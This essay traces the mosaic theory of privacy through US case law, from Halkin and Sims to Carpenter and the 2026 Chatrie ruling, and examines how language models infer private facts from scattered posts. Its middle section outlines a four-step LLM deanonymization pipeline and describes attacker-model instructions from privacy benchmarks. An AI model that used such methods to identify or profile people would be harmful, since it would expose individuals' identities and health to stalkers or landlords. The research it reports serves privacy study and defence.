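# Language Model Inference from Scattered Data and the Mosaic Theory of Privacy

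## What the mosaic theory and model inference are

The mosaic theory is the view that one should judge a set of facts as a whole, because together they reveal what none of them reveals alone. American lawyers have used it to argue for keeping government records secret and, later, for limiting how police track people. The theory is now also relevant to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can read a person's scattered remarks and work out things the person never wrote down.

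In an invented case, a resident of a city of 8 million people posts on a public forum under a pseudonym. In separate posts, the resident mentions working nights, living beside a particular tram line, speaking Portuguese at home, keeping a greyhound and having a young child. The resident also complains about having to visit a hospital every third Tuesday. No post includes a name, address or diagnosis.

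Many people in such a city work nights, and many live along the tram line. Far fewer do both, and fewer still also speak Portuguese at home. Adding the greyhound and the child may shrink the group to a handful of households, perhaps to one. The posts contain no name, but a neighbour could supply it, as could anyone who finds a greyhound rescue group's web page with a captioned photograph of a family and its new dog.

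The inference about illness comes from the complaint about Tuesdays and some ordinary medical knowledge. A fixed three-week interval suggests a course of treatment more than a check-up, and many chemotherapy regimens repeat every three weeks. Cancer is therefore a fair guess, but other treatments follow a similar schedule, and the patient could be the child, or a parent whom the resident drives to the hospital.

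The complaint by itself suggests that someone in a city of 8 million may have cancer, which identifies no one. The other five remarks identify a household but reveal little that its members would mind a neighbour knowing. Only the full set links a probable illness to a particular person.

Intelligence agencies have long worked this way. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes the theory as a basic precept of intelligence gathering, under which items of little or no use to whoever holds them become significant when combined with others, because the combination shows how they relate. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, cautions that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over who may collect or withhold information. The resident's posts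 clearly reveal more together than separately, but it is harder to decide what anyone should do about it.

### Collecting, combining, inferring and acting

Words like "surveillance" and "profiling" don't distinguish between four different acts. Collecting means obtaining the items, for example by copying the resident's posts, buying a file from a data broker, or ordering a phone company to hand over its records. Combining means putting items about one person side by side. The resident has already done some of this by using a single username, and someone who suspects that an account on a dog owners' forum is also the resident's would have to do the rest. Inferring means deriving a fact that none of the items states, such as the illness. Acting means using the result, as when a landlord declines to renew the resident's lease or a stalker waits outside the hospital on a Tuesday.

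These can occur separately. An archive can store every post on a forum without sorting them by author, and a complete dossier on the resident can go unread. A landlord can also act on a wrong inference, and a resident in perfect health can lose the flat as a result.

The line between collecting and inferring is the hardest to draw. A location record can show that a phone was at a hospital, but the reader of the record has to infer the reason for the visit. The US government relied on this gap in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone location data, when it argued that a single stop at a doctor's office does not identify why the person went. Eight stops at three-week intervals would come much closer to identifying the reason.

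Skilful searching can also look like inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, distinguish a model that works as a search engine, finding a fact that is already online, from one that works as an inference engine, deducing a fact from material that does not state it. Their example of the search engine is a ChatGPT research tool that found the name of someone's cat in a comment inside a web page's code. A model would have to infer the resident's illness, because it is not on any page.

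*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction within a single conversation. A system first extracts facts the user stated, then draws conclusions the user didn't state. The paper counts only the conclusions as inferences. Earlier privacy research often used the word for both, so a published success rate for "inference" may include some extraction of stated facts.

*InferPriv* (2026), which tests what AI assistants' messages can reveal, makes this distinction in its instructions to the model that plays the attacker. Being unavailable at a certain time does not count as a private attribute, so the attacker has to name the reason. Under that rule, "never free on every third Tuesday" is an observation from which the attacker might infer "having chemotherapy." The instructions also require the attacker not to confuse the writer with relatives, a mistake that a hasty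 reader of the resident's posts would make.

### How a language model infers

A language model learns by predicting enormous quantities of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers as it goes. Those numbers come to capture which words, places, habits and kinds of people tend to occur together. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, points out that mundane data about other people can contribute to a sensitive inference about any individual. The resident cannot stop a model from learning what a three-week hospital cycle usually means, because the model learns that from data about other people. Sometimes a single association is enough to support an inference. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, describe a commenter who complained about an intersection where they always got stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, an OpenAI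 model of the time, placed the commenter in Melbourne, because drivers make that manoeuvre there but in few other places.

Most remarks reveal less than that, so the model usually has to reason over several. It can write out intermediate steps, list possible explanations and check each against the remaining posts. In the resident's case, a model might first guess a nurse from the night work and the hospital, then drop that guess because nurses do not usually call a shift a visit.

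Given tools, a model can go on from a description to a name. It then works as an agent, choosing and carrying out its own steps. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built one such system. A model first summarized a person's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. The agent took the profile, searched the web, compared what it found with the clues, and either named somebody or abstained. For matching accounts in bulk they used a more rigid procedure with four steps:

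- A model extracts the identifying details from each account's posts.
- Software converts each summary into a string of numbers, arranged so that similar profiles lie close together, and pulls out the nearest candidates.
- A model reasons over that shortlist and picks the likeliest match.
- A confidence score lets the operator decide how many wrong names to tolerate in exchange for more right ones.

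A skilled human investigator would notice the same clues, as Lermen and colleagues stress, but models reduce the effort required. Until recently, the resident could rely on practical obscurity, the protection that scattered records have because finding and combining them takes effort, and few people were worth hours of an investigator's time. People also have trouble judging how much they are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans which traits a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance.

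Inferences that are easy to make can also be wrong. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models may invent attributes for a person when the context contains too little information to identify that person.

### Inference and memorization

Much of the worry about privacy and language models is about memorization rather than inference. Memorization means that a model repeats material from its training data, either word for word or, as Staufer explains, in a paraphrase with the same meaning. Staab and colleagues point out that memorization can expose only what the training data contained, whereas inference works on any text given to the model. A model that finished training last year cannot have memorized posts the resident wrote yesterday, but it can still draw the conclusion from them. For the same reason, removing a person's posts from the training data prevents the model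 from repeating them but does not prevent inference.

Researchers have studied memorization far more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, 5.8% with inferring attributes and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts. They think this balance is wrong. They see little risk in a model repeating text from its main training word for word, especially if the text appeared fewer than four times. They are more concerned about fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller body of data, because it makes memorization much more likely.

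Inference and recall are not always easy to tell apart in an experiment. If a model's training data included the resident's forum and a page linking the username to a name, the model could identify the resident from memory and appear to have inferred the name. Staab and colleagues tested for this in the Reddit comments they used, and found no memorization beyond a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues could not settle the question as clearly, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. They suspect that most models were trained on Reddit and Hacker News, a technology forum, but not on profiles from the professional network LinkedIn. Their main evidence against recall is that results improved substantially when the models did more reasoning. This suggests inference, though longer reasoning might also help a model remember.

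Inference relies on training for background knowledge. GPT-4 had to learn from its training data that hook turns are associated with Melbourne, but it used that fact about a city to infer a fact about a person who need not have appeared in the data.

### The Fourth Amendment and its limits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. "Search" has a technical meaning there, so typing a name into Google is not a search merely because people call it one. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the two tests that courts use. Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on a constitutionally protected area to obtain information, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and that society recognizes as reasonable.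 A search has to be reasonable, which ordinarily means that officers must first show probable cause and get a warrant. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, explains that under the traditional rule, observing what someone has already exposed to the public is not a search. Under that rule, an officer who reads the resident's posts has not conducted a search.

Courts have usually applied these tests one step at a time, which Kerr calls the sequential approach. In his example, an officer sees expensive stereo equipment in an apartment, moves it to find the serial number, and writes the number down. A court decides separately whether moving the equipment was a search and whether recording the number was. If no single step is a search, the sequence is not one either. The Fourth Amendment form of the mosaic theory lets a court look at the sequence as a whole and find a search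 even though no step was one. A federal appeals court did this in 2010 with four weeks of GPS tracking. Kerr, who named this form of the theory, thinks courts should reject it, largely because they would have to decide how much watching is too much and which acts to count together.

The third-party doctrine also puts much information outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the checks and deposit slips his bank kept. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed. In both cases, the Court reasoned that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine*, traces the idea to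 *Katz v. United States*, the 1967 decision that extended the Amendment from property to privacy but left unprotected whatever a person knowingly exposes to the public.

A broad reading of the doctrine would cover the pet shop's record of the resident's purchases and perhaps the forum's record of logins, along with much else that companies hold about their customers. But the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records in 2018 and again in *Chatrie*, reasoning that these records reveal far more than checks do and that phone users do not share them in any ordinary sense.

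The Fourth Amendment restricts only governments. A landlord, employer or former partner who pastes the resident's posts into a chatbot does not violate it, though other laws may apply.

Someone may therefore hold all of the resident's posts lawfully, combine them without further intrusion, and use a model to infer the one fact the resident meant to keep private. The question is whether inferring that fact is a wrong or a danger in itself, apart from the earlier collection and any later action. The answer affects whether government officials should need a warrant or some other permission before they run a model over data they already have. It also affects when companies should have their models decline to combine details about a person, given that each request may look as harmless as each post.

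## How courts came to treat a compilation as more than its parts

In three kinds of dispute, American judges have relied on the idea that a compilation reveals more than its parts. In the oldest, the government wants to withhold its own secrets. In another, someone requests a file the government holds on a private person. In the most recent, a defendant argues that the police needed a warrant for such extensive surveillance. The factual claim is similar each time, but it helps different people, and judges have checked it far more closely in some disputes than in others.

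### Government secrets

The comparison with a mosaic appears in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and groups who had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international calls and telegrams without warrants. Other agencies had given the NSA watchlists that included the names of about 1,200 Americans, and the NSA's computers picked out messages containing them. To win, the plaintiffs had to show that the NSA had acquired their own messages. The government refused to confirm or deny this and invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security.

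The plaintiffs argued that merely confirming or denying whether the NSA had acquired their messages would reveal nothing about its methods. Judge Roger Robb called this naive. A foreign government that had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs over different cables and radio links could work out which links the NSA was monitoring if it learned whose messages had been acquired and whose had been missed. Robb compared intelligence work in the computer age to assembling a mosaic from thousands of innocuous-looking pieces, and the court upheld the privilege in full.

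In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption covers them. The requesters wanted to know which researchers and institutions had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research into brainwashing and interrogation. A statute required the agency's director to protect intelligence sources, and the Court counted the researchers as sources. Someone familiar with the project could often deduce from a university's name who had done the work there, so the Court let the director withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might lead an observer to a source. The Court also gave the example of an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone could read. A foreign government could still learn something from the fact that the CIA subscribed to it.

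Both courts considered the items together because they feared that an adversary could draw a conclusion from them that no single item contained. Neither court asked the government to show in public how an adversary would do this. The *Halkin* judges read secret affidavits and gave the government's claim "utmost deference", and the *Sims* Court also deferred heavily to the director.

Courts have good reasons to defer to intelligence agencies. The importance of a detail depends on what else an adversary knows, and an agency can estimate that better than a judge can. The *Sims* Court added that explaining why a detail is sensitive may itself reveal information. A court also cannot make information secret again after releasing it.

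Pozen accepts that the theory is essentially valid but objects to how agencies use it. In Pozen's view, they have made unfalsifiable claims that fit poorly with FOIA's text and purpose and invite abuse. Pozen expanded on this in a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. Agencies can apply the argument to almost any record, and a requester cannot rebut a prediction about what unknown adversaries might do by unknown means. The argument is therefore tempting when an agency's other grounds for secrecy are weak. Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government closed a class of deportation hearings to the press and public without examining the risk in each, and the court accepted this while remarking that it could not see the mosaic itself.

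Some judges had raised similar objections long before. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *Halkin*, Judge David Bazelon protested that Senate hearings had already exposed much of one of the two NSA programs at issue. He also thought it absurd that people suing over a violation of their constitutional rights should get a less searching review than an ordinary FOIA requester. In *Sims*, Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that the CIA could have relied on FOIA's exemption for classified documents, under which judges check the classification for themselves, but had refused even after the trial judge delayed an order to give it the chance. Marshall objected to the lack of checking but did not doubt that such inferences work, and his narrower reading of the law still protected details that could lead an observer to a confidential source.

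Agencies and courts can sometimes check mosaic claims. In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit described an exercise that the FBI had called Operation Mosaic. The bureau's director, William Webster, wrote in 1982 that records released under FOIA could reveal sensitive FBI sources when combined with records released at other times or with what a requester already knew. Pozen told WNYC that the government had lost only one FOIA case in which it made a mosaic claim, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked how often the FBI used a power to search without promptly telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt to the pattern, but the judge analysed that claim independently, found it too weak and ordered the figures released. Pozen recommended that courts keep deferring to agencies without abandoning their own review.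 An agency could often tell a judge, in private if necessary, which items an adversary would combine and what the adversary would then know.

### The rap sheet and practical obscurity

In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court made compilation a reason for protecting private people. The FBI keeps "rap sheets" on millions of people, each listing a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments. Journalists had asked for the sheets of the Medico brothers, whom they suspected of ties to organized crime and to a corrupt congressman. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, one of the requesters, the FBI released the brothers' files as they died. It still refused to release the rap sheet of Charles Medico, the last survivor.

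Police stations and courthouses already held much of this information in records open to the public. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, nevertheless saw "a vast difference" between scattered records that someone might find after a diligent search and a computerized summary kept in one place. The scattered records had practical obscurity, and the person they described had a privacy interest in keeping it. On the public interest in disclosure, Stevens reasoned that FOIA exists to show what the government is doing, and that a private citizen's criminal history reveals little about that. The Court let the FBI withhold such rap sheets as a class, without weighing each request. Two justices agreed only with the result. The Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) concluded more broadly that people can keep a substantial privacy interest in facts that were once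 public.

*Reporters Committee* resembles the mosaic theory, but the Court did not need to rely on what a reader might infer from the compiled records, such as a drinking problem from a run of arrests. A rap sheet only lists events, so a researcher who visited every courthouse would learn the same facts, with much more effort. The Court also decided only what the government must disclose under a statute, so the FBI could go on compiling and using the sheets.

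A less famous FOIA case came closer to the resident's situation. The Justice Department reported in 1982 that a trial court had let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it supplied to the office of Congress's physician. The lists named no patients, but the judge reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could use the lists to learn about members' illnesses, much as a reader of the resident's posts might infer chemotherapy from a three-week cycle. The appeals court reversed in 1983 because it saw only a possibility that anyone would identify a particular patient. In *Sims*, by contrast, the government could withhold a detail merely because it might lead an observer to an intelligence source.

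### Twenty-eight days of GPS tracking

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law through a drug case. In 2004 investigators suspected Antoine Jones, who owned a nightclub in Washington, and Lawrence Maynard, who managed it, of running a large cocaine operation. They tapped phones, watched the club's door with a camera and followed the two men. They also obtained a warrant to put a GPS device on the car Jones drove. The warrant covered only the District of Columbia, but they installed the device in Maryland, and a day late, so the prosecution had to defend the tracking as if there had been no warrant.

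The device was accurate to within 50 to 100 feet and reported the car's position every seven seconds while it was moving. Over 28 days it produced more than 2,000 pages of data, which tied Jones to a house where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge excluded only the readings from inside Jones's garage. The rest seemed admissible under *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police had followed a car with a radio beeper and the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from place to place.

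The D.C. Circuit reversed Jones's conviction in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Judge Douglas Ginsburg found that *Knotts* did not control, because the justices there had left open what rule would apply to dragnet surveillance. As Kerr recounts the opinion, Ginsburg then gave two reasons why a month of driving is not exposed to the public even though every trip is. First, the chance that one stranger would see all of it is practically nil. Second, the whole record reveals things that no single trip does: what a person does repeatedly, what the person never does, and which visits go together. One trip to a gynecologist tells an observer little, but a stop at a baby supply store a few weeks later changes its meaning. Ginsburg cited *Reporters Committee* for the idea that a whole can exceed its parts, but he went further than Stevens had, because he was concerned that a compilation could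 support new conclusions as well as save effort.

In *Maynard*, then, the court clearly based its decision on cumulative reasoning. Judge David Sentelle, dissenting when the full court refused to reconsider, answered that any number of parts worth nothing still add up to nothing. This would be right if each trip carried a fixed amount of information. But the significance of a trip depends on the others, and some facts, such as a habit of going every Sunday, can be learned only from the series. Sentelle's point is stronger as a claim about law, because if the police may lawfully watch each trip, anyone defending the decision has to explain why they may not remember the earlier ones.

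The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), and all nine justices agreed that there had been a search but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the police had searched the car by trespassing on it to attach the device. The Court therefore did not have to decide how much tracking is too much, and Scalia was openly sceptical of attempts to do so.

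Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately for four justices who disagreed with the trespass reasoning. He wrote that people expect that, for most crimes, the police would not, and mostly could not, record a car's every movement for a very long time. In his view, short-term tracking therefore remained lawful under *Knotts*, but four weeks was "surely" too long, though an extraordinary offence might justify prolonged tracking. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's majority opinion and also wrote her own concurrence, which asked whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and sexual habits more or less at will.

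Five justices had therefore expressed support for treating long tracking differently, but their views were not part of the Court's holding. Sotomayor wrote explicitly about privacy in "the sum" of a person's public movements. Alito's opinion is harder to classify. It relies on the length of the tracking, and Kerr reads it as a version of the mosaic theory, although Alito never explained what four weeks reveal that four days do not. Priscilla Smith argues that both supporters and critics have made too much of aggregation in the two opinions. On her reading, the justices were worried about technology that runs without human control and so is easily overused. That worry would apply to a tracker from the first day, but not to officers who watched in person for a month.

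### Phone records in *Carpenter*

After losing in the Supreme Court, prosecutors sought to try Jones again using four months of cell-site records, the phone company's log of which towers a phone had connected to. They had obtained the records with court orders that required less than probable cause. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) involved similar records, 12,898 location points that investigators had collected for Timothy Carpenter over 127 days. The police had attached nothing to Carpenter's property, so there was no trespass to rely on.

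Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that people have a legitimate expectation of privacy in the record of their physical movements and that obtaining seven days of it was a search. The majority cited how revealing the records are, how much they cover, and how automatically a phone creates them, both for this holding and for refusing to apply the third-party doctrine. The ruling did not cover live tracking, ordinary security cameras or "tower dumps", which list every phone that used a tower during a given period. The Court also declined to say whether obtaining fewer than seven days of records would be free of Fourth Amendment limits.

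This reasoning is cumulative because the majority considered the record as a whole and relied on what it shows about a person's life. But the Court did not rely on quantity alone. In *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, Wilson (2021) reads the Court as asking first whether a type of data could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy once aggregated, and only then whether the police obtained enough of it in the case at hand. The *Jones* concurrences had combined these questions. Wilson prefers the newer approach because it lets judges rule on a type of data in advance.

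### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr made the main case against the mosaic theory in 2012, between *Jones* and *Carpenter*, though he shared the worry behind it. Computers had made mass tracking cheap, and courts have often tightened Fourth Amendment rules when a new technology gave the police more power. But police had always pieced harmless facts together to build probable cause, and courts had regarded this as good detective work. Judges who wanted to call some of this work a search would have to specify which parts qualified.

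Courts would need a standard, and the opinions in *Maynard* and *Jones* offered three. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might have seen, Alito what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor what the government could learn at will. Kerr doubts that the public knows enough about investigations for Alito's test to work. People get their ideas about policing from television, so a popular drama about high-tech detectives could change what they expect and thereby reduce everyone's constitutional rights. David Gray and Danielle Citron, two law professors whose reply Wilson describes, would instead ask whether a technology is capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance, given what it can do, how widely it can operate and how cheap it is to use. The *Carpenter* majority also paid more attention to the data than to public opinion. Focusing on the data answers much of the objection, though a judge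 still has to decide when the data reveals too much.

Courts would also have to decide which acts to group. Suppose that seven days of GPS tracking is a search, and that the police use GPS for six days, use phone records for three and watch in person for one. Kerr asks whether that counts as ten days or six. Grouping is also a question when state officers track someone for five days and federal officers for another five, perhaps without knowing about each other. Gray and Citron's approach avoids this counting because it treats any use of certain technologies as a search.

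That answer works by giving up part of the theory. It doesn't address an investigator who takes a little from each of several sources, none powerful enough to count as a search by itself, though this is how someone would identify the resident. *Social Networks, Government Surveillance, and the Fourth Amendment Mosaic Theory* tries to extend the theory beyond location by treating a group of online communications as something that may deserve protection as a whole. It also warns that the theory could endanger established police methods, including undercover informants and even brief human surveillance. Kerr's objection about combining different methods largely stands.

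The choice of period raises similar problems. Alito gave no reason why 28 days was too many, and Kerr asks whether 14 days would be, or 3.6. Counting the days is also hard if a device switches on for one hour a day or records a single position each month, or if police track a suspect for five days, stop, and track the same person for three more days several years later. A week of GPS data also reveals far more about someone who drives constantly than about someone who rarely drives. Gray and Citron reply that Fourth Amendment law is full of lines that are just as hard to draw. Their reply has merit, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a judge must ordinarily review the grounds for a warrantless arrest within 48 hours, a number not found in the Constitution. Legislators can choose numbers even more freely. Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, drafted a model statute with different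 requirements for different lengths of surveillance, using limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Renee Hutchins and co-authors (2014) looked to machine learning for help in setting the threshold.

A fixed number of days would at least tell officers when they need a warrant. Without one, as Wilson explains, they may learn that they needed a warrant only after searching without it. Kerr's hypothetical about the two drivers is harder to answer, because a rule based on the number of days does not account for what the surveillance reveals.

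The last group of problems concerns warrants and remedies. A warrant must describe the place to be searched, and a mosaic has no single place. If tracking becomes a search after seven days and the police track someone for ten, a court might exclude all the evidence or only the last three days of it. The court would also have to decide who may challenge the tracking. In one case that Kerr describes, three drug conspirators shared three cars, and police had tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. If officers cross an unclear line innocently, the evidence may still be admissible under the good-faith exception, which would leave the defendant with no remedy for the violation.

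Supporters had little to say about these details. Kerr quotes one group of scholars who wrote that resolving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Several prominent privacy scholars signed a brief in *Jones* observing that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere. The better reply is to treat a whole type of data as protected. A warrant for phone-location records can name one account and a range of dates, which is about as specific as naming a house. If even the first record is protected, a court doesn't have to find the day on which lawful tracking became a search. Like grouping, though, this approach helps with a single source of data but does little about a picture that the police assemble from many sources.

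Kerr also feared that the theory would discourage legislation. Congress had passed privacy statutes after the Supreme Court denied constitutional protection to bank records and dialed phone numbers, but it might not act if judges seemed to be handling the problem. Kerr cited two bills on location tracking that had stalled after *Jones*, but admitted that this proves little. Alito's opinion may even encourage legislation. Alito called the four-week judgment the best the Court could do while Congress and most states had no statute on GPS tracking, which might mean that legislators could replace the constitutional rule by writing one.

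In 2012, Kerr argued that courts should treat a technique as either always a search or never one, and that the Court should overrule *Knotts* if GPS had changed the balance too much. After *Carpenter*, Kerr proposed a similar "source rule", under which learning any fact from a protected type of record would be a search, even if the police looked at a single entry. A type of record would qualify if nobody could have collected it before the digital age, if it is created without a meaningful choice by the person, and if it tends to reveal an intimate picture of their life. Gray and Citron are more sympathetic to the mosaic theory, but they also propose a rule about types of technology. Both proposals use cumulative reasoning to explain why certain data deserve protection, but neither requires a judge to assess how much the combined data reveal in each case.

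### The lower courts after *Carpenter*

Lower courts had split over the theory before *Carpenter*. In 2012 a federal judge in Maryland rejected it for cell-site records, while South Dakota's Supreme Court required a warrant for extended GPS tracking. Wilson surveyed the decisions after *Carpenter* and found that many courts had followed it in considering the kind of information involved. A Florida appeals court held in 2018 that police need a warrant to use a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower to locate a phone. Washington's Supreme Court went further in 2019, treating a single request for a phone's current location as a search and calling attempts to draw a line by duration arbitrary. That rule draws partly on *Carpenter* but no longer depends on aggregation.

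In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts considered four licence-plate cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod. It accepted that enough cameras in enough places could amount to a search but found that these four did not, and it conceded that it could not say precisely how detailed a picture of someone's movements the cameras would have to produce. Later that year, in *Commonwealth v. Mora*, the same court held under the state constitution that police had conducted a search by aiming hidden cameras at suspects' homes for months. It again declined to say where the boundary lay. These decisions suggest that judges can apply the theory to clear cases without answering all of Kerr's questions, though they leave police unsure about the cases in between.

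Federal judges disagreed about whether months of filming a home with similar cameras counted as a search. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the appeals court in Chicago held that about 18 months of filming the outside of a house was not a search, and noted that the Supreme Court had never required courts to use the mosaic theory. The next year, the appeals court in Boston split three to three over eight months of filming in *United States v. Moore-Bush*.

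Courts in these years used cumulative reasoning most fully in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to photograph about 90% of the city from planes for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single dot, and the company normally kept the images for 45 days so that analysts could follow dots to and from the scene of a crime. A trial judge refused to consider the images from different days together, partly because the planes did not fly at night and so lost track of everyone each evening.

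The full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, reversed. The majority distinguished the brief tracking that police could always do from prolonged tracking that exposes habits and patterns. It placed the program in the second category despite the nightly gaps, because people tend to start and end their days at home and the police could combine the images with other information to work out who a dot was. The majority held that accessing the data was a search, although no single image identified anyone. Baltimore had by then stopped the flights, and the remaining dispute was over images the police still held.

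## The 2026 Chatrie decision and the question of quantity

In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court declined to say whether police could obtain less than a week of phone-location records free of Fourth Amendment limits. The Court answered on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of location data. If a compilation deserves protection because of how much it reveals as a whole, it is not obvious why two hours of data should qualify.

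### The robbery and the three-step warrant

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could learn nothing more. On June 14 they applied for a geofence warrant, which police use to find out from a company whose phones were in a given place at a given time. In most requests for location data, police already have a suspect and want to know where that person went.

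The company was Google, which ran a service called Location History. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and it worked out a standard procedure with law enforcement officials. The Midlothian warrant followed it:

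1. Google handed over location data, without names, for every user within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The officers picked nine of the 19. Google supplied more data on them, still without names, covering two hours and including places outside the circle.
3. The officers picked three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

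The warrant gave the officers very little guidance on how to choose among the devices. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they had first asked for the additional data and account information on all 19, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The data for three of the nine phones showed trips to or from private homes, a school and a hospital. Leaving out names protects people less when a trace leads to a home, because anyone can look up who lives there.

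### The holding and the questions left for the lower court

The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held instead that there had been no search, and the full court then split seven to seven on that point.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through property law. Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. Barrett wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

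The majority held that police conduct a search when they access a phone user's Location History, even if they look at only two hours of it and get it from a company. The Court did not decide whether this search was reasonable. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause at each of the three steps. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps failed, because the officers had made choices that belonged to a magistrate.

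Chatrie also challenged the first step, arguing that Google had to look through every user's records to find the phones inside the circle. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that this argument would also threaten tower dumps and warrants to identify people who searched for a particular phrase, such as the name of a poison. The majority did not rule on this argument.

Chatrie may gain nothing from winning, because the Fourth Circuit can still admit the evidence on good-faith grounds. Most of that court's judges had already accepted those grounds, and Alito called the Supreme Court's decision an advisory opinion because it left their conclusion in place. Kagan replied that courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide the police. But the decision will guide police in few future requests to Google for Location History. In July 2025 the company began storing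 that data on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it.

### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that if, as the mosaic theory holds, long tracking is a search because it exposes patterns, then tracking too short to expose a pattern should not be a search. Kagan gave several answers, not all based on the same idea.

One was that a short record can be revealing too. She borrowed a list from Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones* of trips that people consider private, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. With a geofence, police can also choose a site, such as a gun show or a political rally, and see who came. This answers the claim that only patterns are private, but it does not contradict the mosaic theory's factual premise. A pair of coordinates reveals a visit to an abortion clinic only when someone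 combines it with a map, although doing so does not require a long period of surveillance.

Many two-hour records show nothing more sensitive than a trip to the supermarket. For those, Kagan relied on what she called a more fundamental point, that Fourth Amendment protection begins before an intrusion "goes too far". The Court held in 2001 that officers searched a house by measuring the heat coming off it, though they saw nothing intimate. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has also conducted a search. In *Katz*, the police conducted a search by recording just 18 minutes of conversation.

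These examples show that quantity does not matter once something is protected. They help less in deciding what is protected, because homes and private telephone conversations are the standard cases of protection. A phone company's or Google's record of someone's movements is protected only because of *Carpenter*, where the Court relied heavily on how much such records reveal.

In a footnote, Kagan asked how a period without Fourth Amendment protection would work. If two hours of data were unprotected, six hours might be, or a day. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. Federal and state investigators might each get their own allowance. Kerr had raised much the same puzzles in 2012 as reasons to reject the mosaic theory, whereas Kagan used them to reject a period without protection. The puzzles are good reasons not to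 count hours, but they support a rule that access is never a search just as well as a rule that it always is.

The government's lawyer also conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but said this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers cannot know in advance what they will find. Quoting a 1948 decision, she wrote that a search is "good or bad when it starts". That principle is hard to reconcile with *Maynard*, in which 28 days of tracking was a search although tracking the first trip alone was not.

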